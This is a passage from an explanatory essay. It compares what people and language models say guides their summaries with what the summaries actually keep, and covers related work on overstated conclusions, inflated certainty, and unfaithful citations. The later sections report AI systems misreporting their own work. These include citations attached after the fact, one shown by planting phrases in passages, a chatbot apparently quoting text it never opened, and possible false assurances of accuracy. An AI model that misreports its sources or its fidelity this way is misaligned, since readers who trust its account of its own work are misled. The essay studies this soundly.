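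For each of the 224 sentences in the articles, Winograd compared a group's average rating with the proportion of the group that had included the sentence in their summaries. The correlation was .186 for poor readers, .598 for good readers and .750 for adults. When he compared each person's ratings with that person's own summaries, the correlations averaged only .097, .161 and .357.

Averaging over a group removes individual quirks, so the group figures were bound to be higher. The quirks were large. When 24 of the children judged two of the articles again six months later, a child's new ratings correlated on average only .20 with the old ones. The correlation between two measures can't exceed the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If the ratings had a reliability of .20, their correlation with the summaries could be at most √.20, or about .45, even if the summaries were perfectly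 reliable. The ratings were probably steadier than that on the day, since six months is a long time for a child. Still, a low correlation for one person could come from careless or changeable ratings as well as from poor self-knowledge.

The poor readers' average ratings, though, correlated .770 with the proportion of the group that picked each sentence as one of the five most important, so unstable ratings don't explain their .186. As a group, they had a fairly consistent view of what was important, but it had little to do with what they put in their summaries.

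Winograd also published the correlations between each group's ratings and the other groups' summaries. These correlations allow a version of the test Nisbett and Wilson proposed, in which a self-report has to be more accurate than an outsider's guess.

| Who rated the sentences | Poor readers' summaries | Good readers' summaries | Adults' summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor readers | .186 | .368 | .301 |
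| Good readers | .407 | .598 | .579 |
| Adults | .461 | .628 | .750 |

Adults' ratings were the best predictor of all three groups' summaries. Both the adults' and the good readers' ratings predicted what the poor readers would keep better than the poor readers' own ratings did. Part of the adults' advantage is statistical, because they agreed with one another much more than the children did, so their averages contain less noise. But that can't be the whole explanation, because the good readers' ratings were more than twice as strongly correlated with the poor readers' summaries as the poor readers' own ratings were, even though the good readers agreed with one another hardly more than the poor readers did.

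Only the adults predicted their own group's summaries better than either set of outsiders did. This is weak evidence of privileged access, because the outsiders were thirteen or fourteen years old. A fairer comparison would have used a second group of adults who rated the sentences without writing summaries.

Sentence position accounts for some of the mismatch. Poor readers took 44% of the ideas in their summaries from the first quarter of the article and 13% from the last, but when they picked the most important sentences, they took about a quarter from each part. Adults drew on the four quarters in almost the same proportions for their summaries (34%, 23%, 18% and 23%) as for their picks (35%, 22%, 19% and 22%). In the last quarter, poor readers rated the sentences they left out as slightly more important on average (3.30) than the ones they used (3.12).

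Winograd concluded that the poor readers seemed to use two unrelated strategies, one for judging importance and one for summarising. He suggested that they lost sight of their own judgements as the article went on and the work became harder. They may also have run out of words, though this is at best a partial explanation. Poor readers mostly copied or paraphrased single sentences, or strung together pieces of several, whereas adults most often combined sentences properly. Someone who copies from the top will use up 60 words early. But the good readers still took more from the end than the poor readers did, even though they fitted no more of the original ideas into their summaries.

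In either case, the poor readers may have told Winograd accurately what they found important, but their ratings didn't describe how they summarised. The sentences they favoured included some full of vivid visual detail.

### Policies without consequences

The children's stated policies were even less informative. In their written answers, 69% of the poor readers and 69% of the good readers mentioned main ideas or important points at least once. Another 17% of the poor readers and 28% of the good readers referred more vaguely to what the article was about. These answers suggest that the two groups had much the same policy, but the relation between their ratings and their summaries was very different.

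Winograd did not compare the methods each child listed with that child's own summaries, so the study gives no correlation between described and actual strategy. The closest evidence is a regression on all the children. Winograd scored each child's summaries by how closely the choice of sentences matched the adults' choices, then calculated how much of the variation in these scores each of several measures explained. How explicitly a child had mentioned main ideas explained less than 2%, which was not statistically significant. How well the child's ratings agreed with the adults' explained 16.4%, even after Winograd controlled for intelligence and skill at reading single words.

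The regression was not a sensitive test of what the children had said, because more than two thirds of them were in the top category, which left little variation. Winograd also warned that written questions can measure such awareness only crudely. The written questions did reveal one misunderstanding. A boy who read slowly seemed to think that summarising an article meant memorising it, and he correctly answered an average of two of the five questions on each article, compared with about four for the children overall.

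Adults, too, can describe sound strategies for summarizing and still write weak summaries. For *Learning From Student Retrospective Reports* (2017), Perin, Grant and colleagues individually interviewed students in developmental courses, which prepare people for college-level work, about how they had written a summary. Some students struggled to say what a summary is, but all of them reported suitable strategies. Even so, their scores on the summary task were low.

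The students may still have described accurately what they did. A student may have looked for the main ideas, as she said, and failed to recognise them. The larger project gives some support to this interpretation. Perin, Raufman and Kalamkarian assessed 211 students at two community colleges, and their regressions, reported in *Developmental Reading and English Assessment in a Researcher-Practitioner Partnership*, suggested that better summarising might depend particularly on better reading comprehension. Brown and Day had found a similar pattern in their third experiment, with 20 junior-college students. These students deleted trivia and repetition as well as university students did, but used topic sentences at roughly the level of seventh graders. A person with that profile could truthfully report leaving out unimportant material and still write a poor summary.

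A student can faithfully report a bad process, so a low score on her summary doesn't show that her report is unfaithful. To find out whether the students' reports were faithful, a researcher would have to check each stated strategy against the summary. For example, if a student says she put the main ideas in her own words, the researcher can count the phrases she copied.

For the 2017 study, Perin, Grant and colleagues also picked students whose descriptions of their work were especially rich and varied. That makes sense for teachers who want to learn what strategies students know about, but nobody can tell from these interviews how the average student would have answered, or whether people who talk well about summarising do it any better than people who don't. In the larger project, Perin and colleagues also found that students' confidence in their reading and writing was high compared with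 their performance. Their teachers were too optimistic as well, so the error was not limited to people judging themselves.

### Reasons given while choosing

A general policy leaves much to interpretation, so it may be better to record people's reasons while they are choosing what to keep. In *Signaling task awareness in think-aloud protocols from students selecting relevant information*, Schellings and Broekkamp (2011) had twelve Dutch tenth graders think aloud while underlining parts of biology texts. The students weren't writing summaries, but underlining isolates selection from condensation because it requires no rewording.

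Each student worked through three texts of about 1,100 words, with a different instruction for each. In one text, students underlined what the author considered most important. In another, they underlined what an imaginary biology teacher, Mr Ringnalda, would want them to know, using a detailed description of his tastes that included his fondness for the names of hormones. In the third, they underlined what they found interesting themselves. Because the researchers had set the purpose of each selection, they could check whether the students' reasons fitted it.

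In the 36 recordings, Schellings and Broekkamp counted 72 definite reasons for selecting or rejecting a particular piece of text. They also counted 101 remarks that gave a label, such as "this is important", but no reason.

Of the definite reasons, 45 concerned the structure of the text. Students called a sentence important because it was a summary, for instance, or unimportant because it was an example. Such reasons were the most common kind in all three tasks. When students were looking for the author's main points, 21 of the 26 reasons were structural. When they were selecting for Mr Ringnalda, 16 reasons concerned structure, 14 mentioned the teacher or a possible test question, and one was personal. When they were supposed to follow their own interests, only 6 of the 15 reasons were personal.

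The instruction affected what students said, since reasons that mentioned the teacher or a test came mostly from the task about the teacher. Yet 31 of the 72 reasons didn't fit the instruction. This has at least two possible explanations. The students may have looked for summaries and topic sentences out of habit, whatever the task, in which case their reasons were faithful but their selections didn't follow the instruction. Or they may have selected for other reasons and given the kind of justification they had learned at school. Schellings and Broekkamp favoured the first explanation because, in an earlier study without thinking aloud, students had tended to underline structurally important passages under all three instructions. They didn't compare what the twelve students said with what the same students underlined, so they could not test a reason against the choice it was meant to explain.

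The labels are just as hard to interpret. A student who says "this is important" may have a clear criterion but find it tedious to repeat for every sentence. Another may recognise the sentence as important so automatically that she has no reason to report. The researchers avoided asking "why?" because having to justify their choices may make students more aware of the task. If a student went quiet, the experimenter asked only what she was thinking. As a result, most selections came without an explanation, and Schellings and Broekkamp suggested that future studies might have to ask "why?" after all.

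An earlier study they describe did find a link between stated reasons and actual choices, unlike Winograd's regression. In 1995, Schellings and Bernadette van Hout-Wolters had 88 tenth graders and their five teachers underline the main points of a biology text, then gave the students a questionnaire about their reasons. Students whose underlining closely matched their teacher's were more likely to say they had chosen points based on what the lessons required. One likely reason for the different result is that the questionnaire was about choices the students had just made, while Winograd's awareness score could rest on a general remark about what summaries are for. The correlation doesn't show that the stated criterion guided the underlining, because good students may be better both at guessing what teachers want and at giving the reasons teachers like to hear.

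### Whether talking changes the summary

Thinking aloud may affect a person's summary, much as writing out a plan may affect a model's. But Schellings and Broekkamp cite two studies of learning in which thinking aloud did not interfere with performance. This agrees with Ericsson and Simon's view of people who simply voice their thoughts. We can't safely assume the same for experts whom an experimenter has asked to describe their rules.

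Researchers could test whether speaking aloud changes what people keep by having some people summarise aloud and others in silence, then comparing the summaries. Brown and Day had each of their experts do both, but they did not report whether the summaries differed. A difference would have meant little anyway, because there were only two experts and two passages.

Researchers can avoid the problem by recording behaviour without asking for a report. Brown, Day and Jones (1983), in *The Development of Plans for Summarizing Texts*, told students to summarise a folk tale as if they were newspaper reporters. When a student had finished, the experimenter said that the editor needed the space and wanted the story in 40 words, and then in 20. The students had learned the tales at home, and the researchers analysed only the 37 who could recall at least 70% of the ideas, so an idea missing from a summary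 had probably been left out deliberately rather than forgotten.

Other people had already rated the ideas on four levels of importance. Students from the seventh grade up included a few ideas from the lower two levels when they could write freely, but dropped almost all of them when limited to 40 words. At 20 words, students of every age kept ideas only from the upper two levels. The order in which ideas disappear therefore shows which ones the students treated as important, without relying on what they say. The students also sorted ideas by importance themselves, but for a different tale from the one they summarised, so their ratings can't be matched idea by idea with what they kept.

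The researchers also gave the students scratch paper and looked at who made rough drafts. Older students drafted more often, but the few younger ones who planned properly did as well as university students. Planning was a better predictor than age of how efficiently students condensed a tale. A draft is evidence of planning even if its writer wouldn't have thought to mention it.

Keystroke logging gives a more detailed record of the same kind. A program stores each key a writer presses and when, so a researcher can replay the writing process, including pauses and deletions. Suppose the log shows that someone summarising the walking text typed a clause about the council and deleted it only after going over the word limit. If she later says she left the council out because funding doesn't affect the result, the log gives a reason to doubt her, since she had thought the funding worth including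 until she ran out of room. If she had instead skipped the sentence while reading and typed nothing about it, the log would not record that decision.

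## Comparing what models call important with what their summaries keep

To learn which ideas in a folk tale students treated as important, Brown and colleagues cut the word limit for their summaries and looked at which ideas disappeared. This method suits language models better than students, because a researcher can ask a model for the same summary at several lengths, start afresh each time and repeat the request for hundreds of documents. In *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models*, Trienes and colleagues (2025) used the method with 13 models, then asked the models to rate how important each kind of information was. They therefore had evidence of both what each model kept and what it rated as important, much as Winograd had for his eighth graders.

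### Ranking topics by how long they survive

The documents were 200 abstracts of randomised medical trials, 185 related-work sections from papers on language processing, 106 discussion sections from astrophysics papers and 90 meeting transcripts. The abstracts averaged 290 words and the transcripts nearly 11,000. The researchers chose tasks such as summarising a related-work section by itself partly because people rarely do them, so a model is unlikely to have seen many human-written examples in training. The models summarised each document five times at each word limit (10, 20, 50, 100 and 200). Only models that could process very long texts summarised the transcripts.

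To compare summaries of different documents, Trienes and colleagues needed a common list of topics for each type of document. They expressed each topic as a question, such as "What was the main intervention used in the study?" OpenAI's GPT-4o read summaries of all five lengths and proposed questions that most documents of a given type would answer. A program then grouped equivalent questions, and the researchers merged the remaining duplicates by hand, leaving 21 questions for the trials, 14 for the related-work sections, 13 for the astrophysics papers and 10 for the meetings.

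A language model then answered each question from the full document and split its answer into single claims. Another model checked which of these claims followed from a given summary. The share that did is the summary's answerability score for that question:

*f*(*t*, *s*) = (1/|*A*|) Σ *e*(*a*, *s*)

Here *t* is the question, *s* is the summary, *A* is the set of claims in the answer, and |*A*| is the number of claims. For each claim *a*, *e*(*a*, *s*) is 1 if the claim follows from the summary and 0 otherwise.

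Suppose the question is "Who took part in the trial?" For the walking text, the answer contains three claims: 180 people took part, they were adults, and they had high blood pressure. The example summary began "In a trial of 180 adults, walking lowered blood pressure", so it supports the first two claims. It doesn't support the third, because walking can also lower normal blood pressure. The score is 2/3, or 0.67.

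That summary is 21 words long, close to the 20-word target. If 20-word summaries of three other trials score 1, 0.5 and 0 on the same question, the average is (0.67 + 1 + 0.5 + 0)/4 = 0.54. A fifth trial would not count towards the average if its abstract didn't describe its participants. Repeating the calculation for every question and length produces a grid. The most important topics are those that still score well in the shortest summaries.

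Even at 10 words, summaries of the medical trials did well at conveying what the study was about and which condition it treated. The study design and the statistical significance of the results appeared mainly in summaries of 100 words or more. Only 26% of the abstracts reported adverse effects, but the summaries of those abstracts mentioned them fairly consistently, so the models did not simply favour topics that are common in trial abstracts.

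These scores depend on how the model condenses information as well as what it selects. If the claim is that eleven walkers dropped out, a summary that mentions "some walkers" gets no credit. Questions with long answers are also at a disadvantage. Answers contained 6.5 claims on average for the trials but almost 30 for the meetings, and a summary that keeps the three most important claims out of 30 scores only 0.1. A low score can therefore mean that the model considered a topic unimportant or that it covered the topic in one general phrase.

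### What the models said was important

To measure stated importance, Trienes and colleagues gave each model the questions for one type of document and asked it to rate them from 1 to 5, with a one-sentence reason for each rating. They repeated this five times, shuffling the questions. They also collected ratings from 18 experts: three physicians for the trials, and five graduate students or academics for each of the other types.

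The table gives Spearman correlations, averaged across the document types, for the six models whose results the researchers list individually. OLMo comes from the Allen Institute for AI, Mixtral from Mistral AI and the Llama models from Meta. For comparison, the "Random" row uses random ratings and randomly assembled summaries.

| Model | Ratings in different runs | Ratings and summaries | Ratings and experts | Summaries and experts |
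|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| Mixtral | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.35 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| GPT-4o | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.25 |
| Random | −0.05 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.22 |

The importance rankings inferred from models' summaries hardly changed from one run to the next, with an average correlation of 0.98. The models' direct ratings of importance changed much more, with an average correlation of 0.45. The correlation between a model's ratings and the rankings inferred from its summaries averaged 0.33. Trienes and colleagues concluded that the models have a consistent notion of importance, but that it "cannot be accessed through introspection".

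The averages make the models look somewhat worse than the table does. The six listed models have a mean correlation of 0.40 between ratings and summaries, so the average of 0.33 must include systems that did worse. Most of these are probably older models such as Llama 2, but at least one of the published averages also seems to include programs that aren't language models. For the meetings, the average correlation between summaries and expert ratings is 0.31, even though the four models listed for that comparison scored between 0.51 and 0.59. The only other models in the study that could take in such long transcripts were GPT-4o, whose meeting summaries the researchers left out because of the cost, and Mistral 7B. Mistral 7B would have needed a correlation of about −0.66 to lower the average that far by itself, so the average more likely includes the simple programs that the researchers used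 for comparison, one of which just takes the beginning of the text.

Some of the weaker models also struggled with summarising. OLMo could not follow length instructions, and the researchers warn that their method may be less reliable for OLMo, Mistral and Llama 2. OLMo's figure of 0.12 is therefore poor evidence about how well a capable summariser can describe its own habits.

### Why random summaries were stable too

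Randomly assembled summaries, which reflect no preferences, had a correlation of 0.92 between runs, so a correlation of 0.98 is weak evidence of firm preferences. Almost any sentence in a trial abstract indicates what the study was about, while perhaps only one mentions side effects. A random selection will therefore usually preserve more of the answer to "What was the study about?" than to "What were the side effects?" Averaging over a hundred or more documents removes most of the random variation, so the questions rank in nearly the same order every time.

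A better test of consistency is whether a model keeps the same claims when it summarises the same document again. Trienes and colleagues measured this with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Alpha was about 0.80 for the trials and 0.75 for the other types of document, so the models' selections were quite consistent, though less so than one would infer from the 0.98. Agreement between runs fell slightly as the summaries got longer, perhaps because models with more room have to choose among many topics of middling importance.

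### Correcting for unstable ratings

If a model gives different ratings each time someone asks, no single set of ratings can match its summaries closely. The same problem limited the correlations for Winograd's individual readers. A standard correction estimates what the correlation would be without this random variation, by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. For GPT-4o-mini, the ratings had a reliability of 0.73 and the summaries 0.98, so the calculation is

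0.56 / √(0.73 × 0.98) = 0.56 / 0.85 ≈ 0.66.

The corresponding figure is about 0.58 for GPT-4o and 0.27 for OLMo. The correction raises the figure for Llama 3.1 8B from 0.36 to 0.60, but this estimate is not very reliable because it depends so heavily on the correction. All of these figures are rough because they combine averages from four types of document and assume that the changes between runs are all noise, when some may come from the order of the questions.

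A researcher could avoid most of the problem by averaging a model's five ratings of each question before comparing them with its summaries. For GPT-4o-mini, this should raise the correlation to about 0.63. But people who ask a chatbot what matters in a text normally ask once, so the uncorrected 0.56 is the better guide for them.

Even a correlation of 0.66 explains only about 44% of the variation in the rankings (0.66²). The question lists were also short. With only ten questions about meetings, an observed correlation of 0.6 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about zero to 0.9, so small differences between models are weak evidence that the models really differ.

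### Mismatches between the two tasks

Differences between the two prompts could also lower the correlation. For the summaries, each model received one document and a word limit, but no information about who would read the result. For the ratings, it received no document or summary. It was told that it was an expert in the field and asked to imagine summarising a document of that type for a typical reader. A model could sensibly leave statistical details out of a summary when no expert readers were mentioned, but rate them as important for an audience of specialists.

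The rating scale also combined two questions. A rating of 4 meant "High importance; I would definitely include this information", which is partly a judgement about what matters and partly a statement about what the rater would include. The "I" refers to an imaginary expert. Trienes and colleagues did not ask any model to predict what its own summaries would contain.

The researchers compared the models' ratings only with the 200-word summaries. They chose this length because its scores matched the experts' ratings best on average. However, the trial abstracts averaged only 290 words, so a 200-word summary didn't have to leave out much, and GPT-4o's summaries of the trials at that length had an average answerability score of 0.81. The method relies on a tight limit to reveal a model's priorities, and the top rating was for "one of the first questions to be answered", so the models' ratings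 may have matched the 10-word or 20-word summaries better. The researchers report only how summaries of those lengths compared with the experts' ratings.

The list of topics may also have lowered the correlation. GPT-4o derived the questions from summaries, so information that models nearly always leave out was unlikely to produce one. In the walking text, for example, the council's funding and the meeting days would probably not have been on the list, so correctly rating them as unimportant could not have raised the correlation. The remaining topics were all at least fairly important, and ranking similar items correctly is harder than separating results from meeting days.

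These problems make "cannot be accessed" too strong a conclusion, but they don't show that the models were introspecting. Under Lindsey's criteria, an introspective report must depend on the internal state it describes. When a model rates topics for documents in general, in a new conversation, there is no particular act of summarising for it to report on.

### Comparing the models with experts

The experts' ratings provide a rough version of Nisbett and Wilson's outsider test. GPT-4o-mini's own ratings had a correlation of 0.56 with its summaries, compared with an average of 0.34 for an individual expert's ratings. The gap was larger for GPT-4o (0.50 versus 0.25). OLMo's ratings predicted its summaries less well than the experts' ratings did.

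GPT-4o-mini's lead over the experts partly reflects how much the experts disagreed with one another. The correlation between two experts ranged from 0.16 for astrophysics to 0.60 for meetings and averaged 0.37. Applying the same correction to the experts' ratings raises their 0.34 to about 0.56, an estimate of how well a consensus of many experts would have predicted GPT-4o-mini's summaries. The corrected figure for the model's own ratings was 0.66, but with so few questions, the difference could easily be due to chance.

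Comparing a model's ratings with another model's would be a stricter test of privileged access than comparing them with a physician's. The models in the study selected broadly similar content, even when different companies had made them, so GPT-4o's ratings might predict GPT-4o-mini's summaries as well as GPT-4o-mini's own ratings do. Trienes and colleagues don't report this comparison, but they have released the models' outputs, so other researchers could make it. Without it, the higher correlations don't count as evidence of privileged access.

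The four most consistent raters also matched the experts better in their ratings than in their summaries. GPT-4o's correlation with the experts was 0.53 for ratings and 0.25 for summaries. This overstates the difference, because only its ratings covered the meetings, where agreement with the experts was highest. Without the meetings, the correlations are still about 0.49 and 0.24. Across all the systems, the average correlation was 0.32 for ratings and 0.24 for summaries.

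An expert who asks GPT-4o what matters in a trial report and gets a sensible answer may trust its summaries to follow the same priorities, but the agreement is mainly between what the model says and what experts say. Trienes and colleagues point out that the experts' ratings may not match their own summaries either. In Winograd's study, poor readers' ratings didn't match what they put in their summaries. Models learn from text in which people explain what a good summary contains, so they could easily reproduce people's stated standards without following them.

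For the trials and related-work sections, the models' summaries matched the experts' ratings about as well as random summaries did. Random summaries reached a correlation of 0.31 for the trials, and GPT-4o-mini was the only listed model to exceed this, at 0.34. For the related-work sections, random summaries reached 0.30 and none of the listed models did better than 0.26. The models did much better than random summaries for the meetings, with correlations above 0.5 compared with 0.16, and somewhat better for astrophysics. One reason may be that 200-word summaries of short texts all keep much the same information.

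### Models released since 2024

All 13 models date from 2024 or earlier, so the correlations are a poor guide to models now in use. The more capable models generally gave more consistent ratings that matched their summaries better, and this trend may have continued. *What Matters to an LLM?* also derives importance distributions from length-controlled summaries, but nobody appears to have repeated the comparison with stated ratings on models from 2025 or 2026.

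*Measuring Alignment With Reader Highlights Net of Position and Length* (2026) addresses a related question and suggests that models' judgements of individual documents are not arbitrary. It compares the sentences that language models ranked as worth keeping with those that readers had highlighted. After allowing for position and length, the models' rankings matched the readers' choices about twice as well as the best of the older word-counting methods did. Models from two companies also agreed with each other. On average, both would keep 46% of the sentences that either would keep, compared with 12% for random selections of the same size.

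The adjustment for position matters because readers often highlight early sentences. After the adjustment, a program that kept only the start of a text showed almost no agreement with readers. A comparison of ratings with summaries would need a similar adjustment. The study of highlights compares models' choices with readers' choices, but it doesn't test whether a model's ranking predicts what the model would put in a summary.

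### Caveats in ratings and in summaries

A model's ratings of how important topics are provide little evidence of how it condenses the text about them. A summary can keep a study's main result but drop the words "in this sample" or "may". A researcher could test a self-report about this by asking the model whether it had kept the source's caveats and then checking the summary. No published study appears to have done this.

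The closest evidence comes from a few examples that Trienes and colleagues published alongside their correlations. The model gave a question about a study's limitations an average rating of 3.6 out of 5 for importance, explaining that limitations are "crucial for interpreting the study's reliability and potential biases". But the question's score in the summaries, converted to the same scale, was 1.1. The model also gave 3.6 to a question about a trial's implications or recommendations, which scored 4.6 in the summaries. Physicians rated that question only 2.0, and one commented that implications were for the reader to decide.

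In these examples, the model described limitations and recommendations as equally important, but its summaries strongly favoured recommendations. These are illustrations the researchers picked, so they don't show how often this happens. Other researchers have measured the loss of caveats on a much larger scale, but without asking models to describe what they had done.

### Summaries that claim more than the study

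Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They looked for three ways a summary can broaden a conclusion. It can make a generic claim about a whole category, without a qualifier such as "some" or "75%". It can change a finding from past to present tense, which extends the finding beyond the people studied. Or it can turn a description into a recommendation.

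One abstract reported that patients given aspirin after a hip or knee replacement for osteoarthritis had more blood clots within 90 days than those given enoxaparin. Llama 3.3 wrote in its summary that enoxaparin "is more effective than aspirin" at preventing clots after such operations. Another abstract described its results as supporting the Mediterranean diet for heart patients. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that the diet "should be considered as a preferred dietary approach".

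The researchers tried three prompts. The simple prompt just asked for a summary, the systematic prompt told the model to take a deep breath and work step by step, and the accuracy prompt told it not to introduce inaccuracies. The table shows how many summaries of 100 medical abstracts contained at least one broad conclusion of these kinds. Twenty of the abstracts themselves contained at least one.

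| Model | Simple prompt | Systematic prompt | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 37 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |

Asking for accuracy made broad conclusions more likely for every model in the table except Claude. Overall, it raised the odds of a broad conclusion by a factor of 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 3.3). Peters and Chin-Yee speculate that telling a model to avoid inaccuracies may resemble telling a person not to think of a pink elephant. The models may also have responded as if the prompt requested a more authoritative tone.

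Human experts overgeneralised less on the same kind of material. The study compared 100 medical articles with expert-written summaries from *NEJM Journal Watch*, which digests new research for doctors. The summaries were not significantly more likely than the articles to contain broad conclusions. The odds of a broad conclusion were almost five times as high in summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the expert summaries. The experts were writing for other doctors, though, and press-release writers might have overgeneralised more.

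The criteria were strict enough that changing "did not result in" to "does not increase" counted as broadening a claim about coffee and heartbeats, although many readers would hardly notice the difference. Peters and Chin-Yee judged only whether the source had made the broader claim, not whether the evidence justified it. Their coding was reliable, since a third researcher who didn't know where the texts came from recoded 100 of them and largely agreed.

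These results show why a model's assurance about its own summary needs checking. A model given the accuracy prompt could easily say that it introduced no inaccuracies, because the instruction is in its context. With that prompt, 61 of ChatGPT-4o's 100 summaries contained a broad conclusion that the abstract did not. If it had said each time that it kept to the scope of the study, it would have been wrong in at least those 61 cases by these criteria. Nobody asked it for such assurances, so the experiment doesn't show whether it would have noticed its own changes.

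### From "may" to "is"

Newer models similarly tend to make uncertain claims sound more certain. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models preserve the confidence of a claim when they rewrite it. In one example, a radiology report mentioned lung disease as one possible explanation for a finding, and the model's paraphrase presented it as the cause.

Five models paraphrased single-sentence scientific findings. GPT-5.4-mini compared each original with its rewritten version, without being told which was which, and judged which expressed more certainty. On a sample of 240 pairs, its judgements agreed with the consensus of human raters better than the average individual rater did. The paraphrases expressed a different level of certainty from the originals in between 38% and 64% of cases. When asked to rewrite the findings as newspaper reports, Claude Haiku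 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite changed the certainty in about three quarters of cases. Most models raised the certainty more often than they lowered it.

Belem and colleagues also tested longer texts, including summaries of academic abstracts. The models altered the certainty of between 15% and 25% of the claims that could be matched to the source. They made claims more certain at least three times as often as they made them less certain. The researchers regard this as initial evidence because they had not fully checked their method for longer texts against human judgements.

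Their experiments with prompts make the backfire effect look less general. They added instructions to preserve the meaning, to avoid unsupported content and finally to preserve the level of certainty. With all three, changes in certainty fell from 51% to 40% for paraphrases and from 64% to 42% for news reports. The instruction about certainty also removed most of the bias towards stronger claims. But the models still changed the certainty of about 40% of the sentences, now making claims weaker about as often as stronger. A model that has followed this instruction only on average could still wrongly tell a reader that it preserved the certainty of a particular claim.

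Belem and colleagues tested whether models strengthen claims they consider true. They asked the models how far they supported or opposed each scientific claim, and found almost no correlation (about −0.1) between the answers and the changes in certainty. This result gives no reason to believe a model that says it dropped "may" because the finding is well established, even though that explanation would be plausible.

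*Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026) found that two models read generic claims, such as "reduces risk" instead of "reduced risk in this trial", as broader than people did. The study showed 18 research conclusions in different wordings to 432 people, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1. Laypeople thought the generic versions applied more widely and were more credible than most scientists did, and the two models gave higher ratings still. These models are newer than the ones whose summaries Peters and Chin-Yee tested, but their ratings suggest that mistaking generic wording for cautious wording is not why models broaden conclusions.

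### Claims that nothing is missing

Users often ask whether a summary has left out anything important. To answer correctly, a model has to notice what is missing, and an experiment on a different task suggests that this is much harder for models than noticing an error. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) describes a test in which models reviewed altered versions of 240 answer keys, each of which originally listed every correct answer to a question. One version of each key had two wrong answers added, and another had two correct answers removed.

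The models found 71% to 86% of the wrong answers but only 10% to 15% of the missing ones. The largest model found more omissions than the others, but only by proposing many additions that didn't belong. A model checking its own summary has an advantage over these reviewers because it can compare the summary with the source instead of having to think of what might be missing. But when the researchers gave a stronger model the full pool of candidate answers and adjusted for false alarms, it was still worse at detecting omissions than errors.

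## Citations as reports of which sources a model used

Many AI search and summarising tools have the model cite a passage for each statement. These citations are self-reports, because each one implies that the model got the statement from that passage. They look more reliable than an ordinary explanation because a reader can open the passage and check that it supports the statement, but the reader cannot check whether the model used the passage.

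### Support and use

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) is an early paper that distinguishes correct citations from faithful ones. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system searches for relevant passages and puts them in the model's context before it answers. The paper calls a citation correct if the cited passage supports the statement, and faithful only if the passage also had a causal effect on the statement.

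Under this definition, an incorrect citation can never be faithful. But a model can misread a passage it used, so it is clearer to separate whether a source supports a claim from whether the model used that source. The walking text gives an example of each combination.

| Does the passage support the statement? | Did the model use the passage? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The model reads sentence C, writes "some walkers dropped out injured" and cites C |
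| Yes | No | The model writes the same clause because people often get hurt in exercise trials, then finds C and cites it |
| No | Yes | The model misreads "Tuesday and Friday" in sentence E, writes that the walkers met from Tuesday to Friday, and cites E |
| No | No | The model writes from general knowledge that high blood pressure can cause strokes, and cites B because it mentions blood pressure |

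The citation to E is wrong, but it would at least lead a reader to the words the model had misread.

Some systems write the whole answer and then search for passages that support it. Wallat and colleagues point out that these post-hoc citations are unfaithful by design, since they cannot reflect how the model produced the answer. Citations that a model writes along with the answer may or may not be faithful.

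Models may rarely rely on memory when they have a suitable passage. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) used probes to classify answers as coming from the context or from what the model had learned in training. When either source would have been enough, the probes assigned 87.1% of answers to the context. This is only an estimate, because the probes did worse when the answer's exact words appeared in an unrelated passage. Memory should matter even less when a model summarises a private document it did not see in training, though the model could still cite the wrong part of that document.

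Whether a citation is correct can also depend on which version of the source someone checks. In some systems, another program shortens the retrieved passages before the model answers, so the model cites the shortened text. *The Attribution-Compression Frontier in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) examined a system that kept about 8% of the text. Its citations scored 0.86 for precision (roughly, the share that support their statements) against the shortened passages, but only 0.12 against the originals. The lower score partly depends on how well an automatic procedure traced the shortened text back to its source. A model that can see only a summary of an earlier conversation could produce the same kind of citation.

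A system can also claim to have read something it never opened. In *Diabolus Ex Machina*, Amanda Guinzburg (2025) published what she described as unedited screenshots of a conversation in which she asked ChatGPT to help her choose which of her essays to send to an agent. A blogger who reposted the exchange noted that ChatGPT quoted lines Guinzburg had not written and appeared to open links that did not work. One conversation doesn't show how often this happens. The developer could settle such a case from its records, which should show whether the system fetched the page but would not show whether the model used it.

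### Moving a citation by planting words

Wallat and colleagues looked for post-hoc citations in Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to give cited answers. They asked it questions that real users had typed into a search engine, supplying five Wikipedia passages each time. They then took a short phrase that the model had cited a source for, such as "Emperor penguin" in answer to a question about the biggest penguin, added it to the end of a different passage, and asked again. The phrase alone is no evidence that the emperor penguin is the biggest, so they treated a citation to the altered passage as a sign that the model already had its answer and was matching words to find a source.

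The original phrase reappeared in 63% to 70% of the new answers, and the researchers counted citations only in those. When they had planted the phrase in a random passage, the model cited that passage 12% of the time (116 of 936 cases). The rate was 57% for relevant passages that the model had not cited before, and 55% for passages it had cited for something else. Wallat and colleagues summarise this by saying that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness. But 57% is how often the model cited the passage with the planted phrase in one condition, so it doesn't mean that more than half of Command R+'s ordinary citations were post-hoc.

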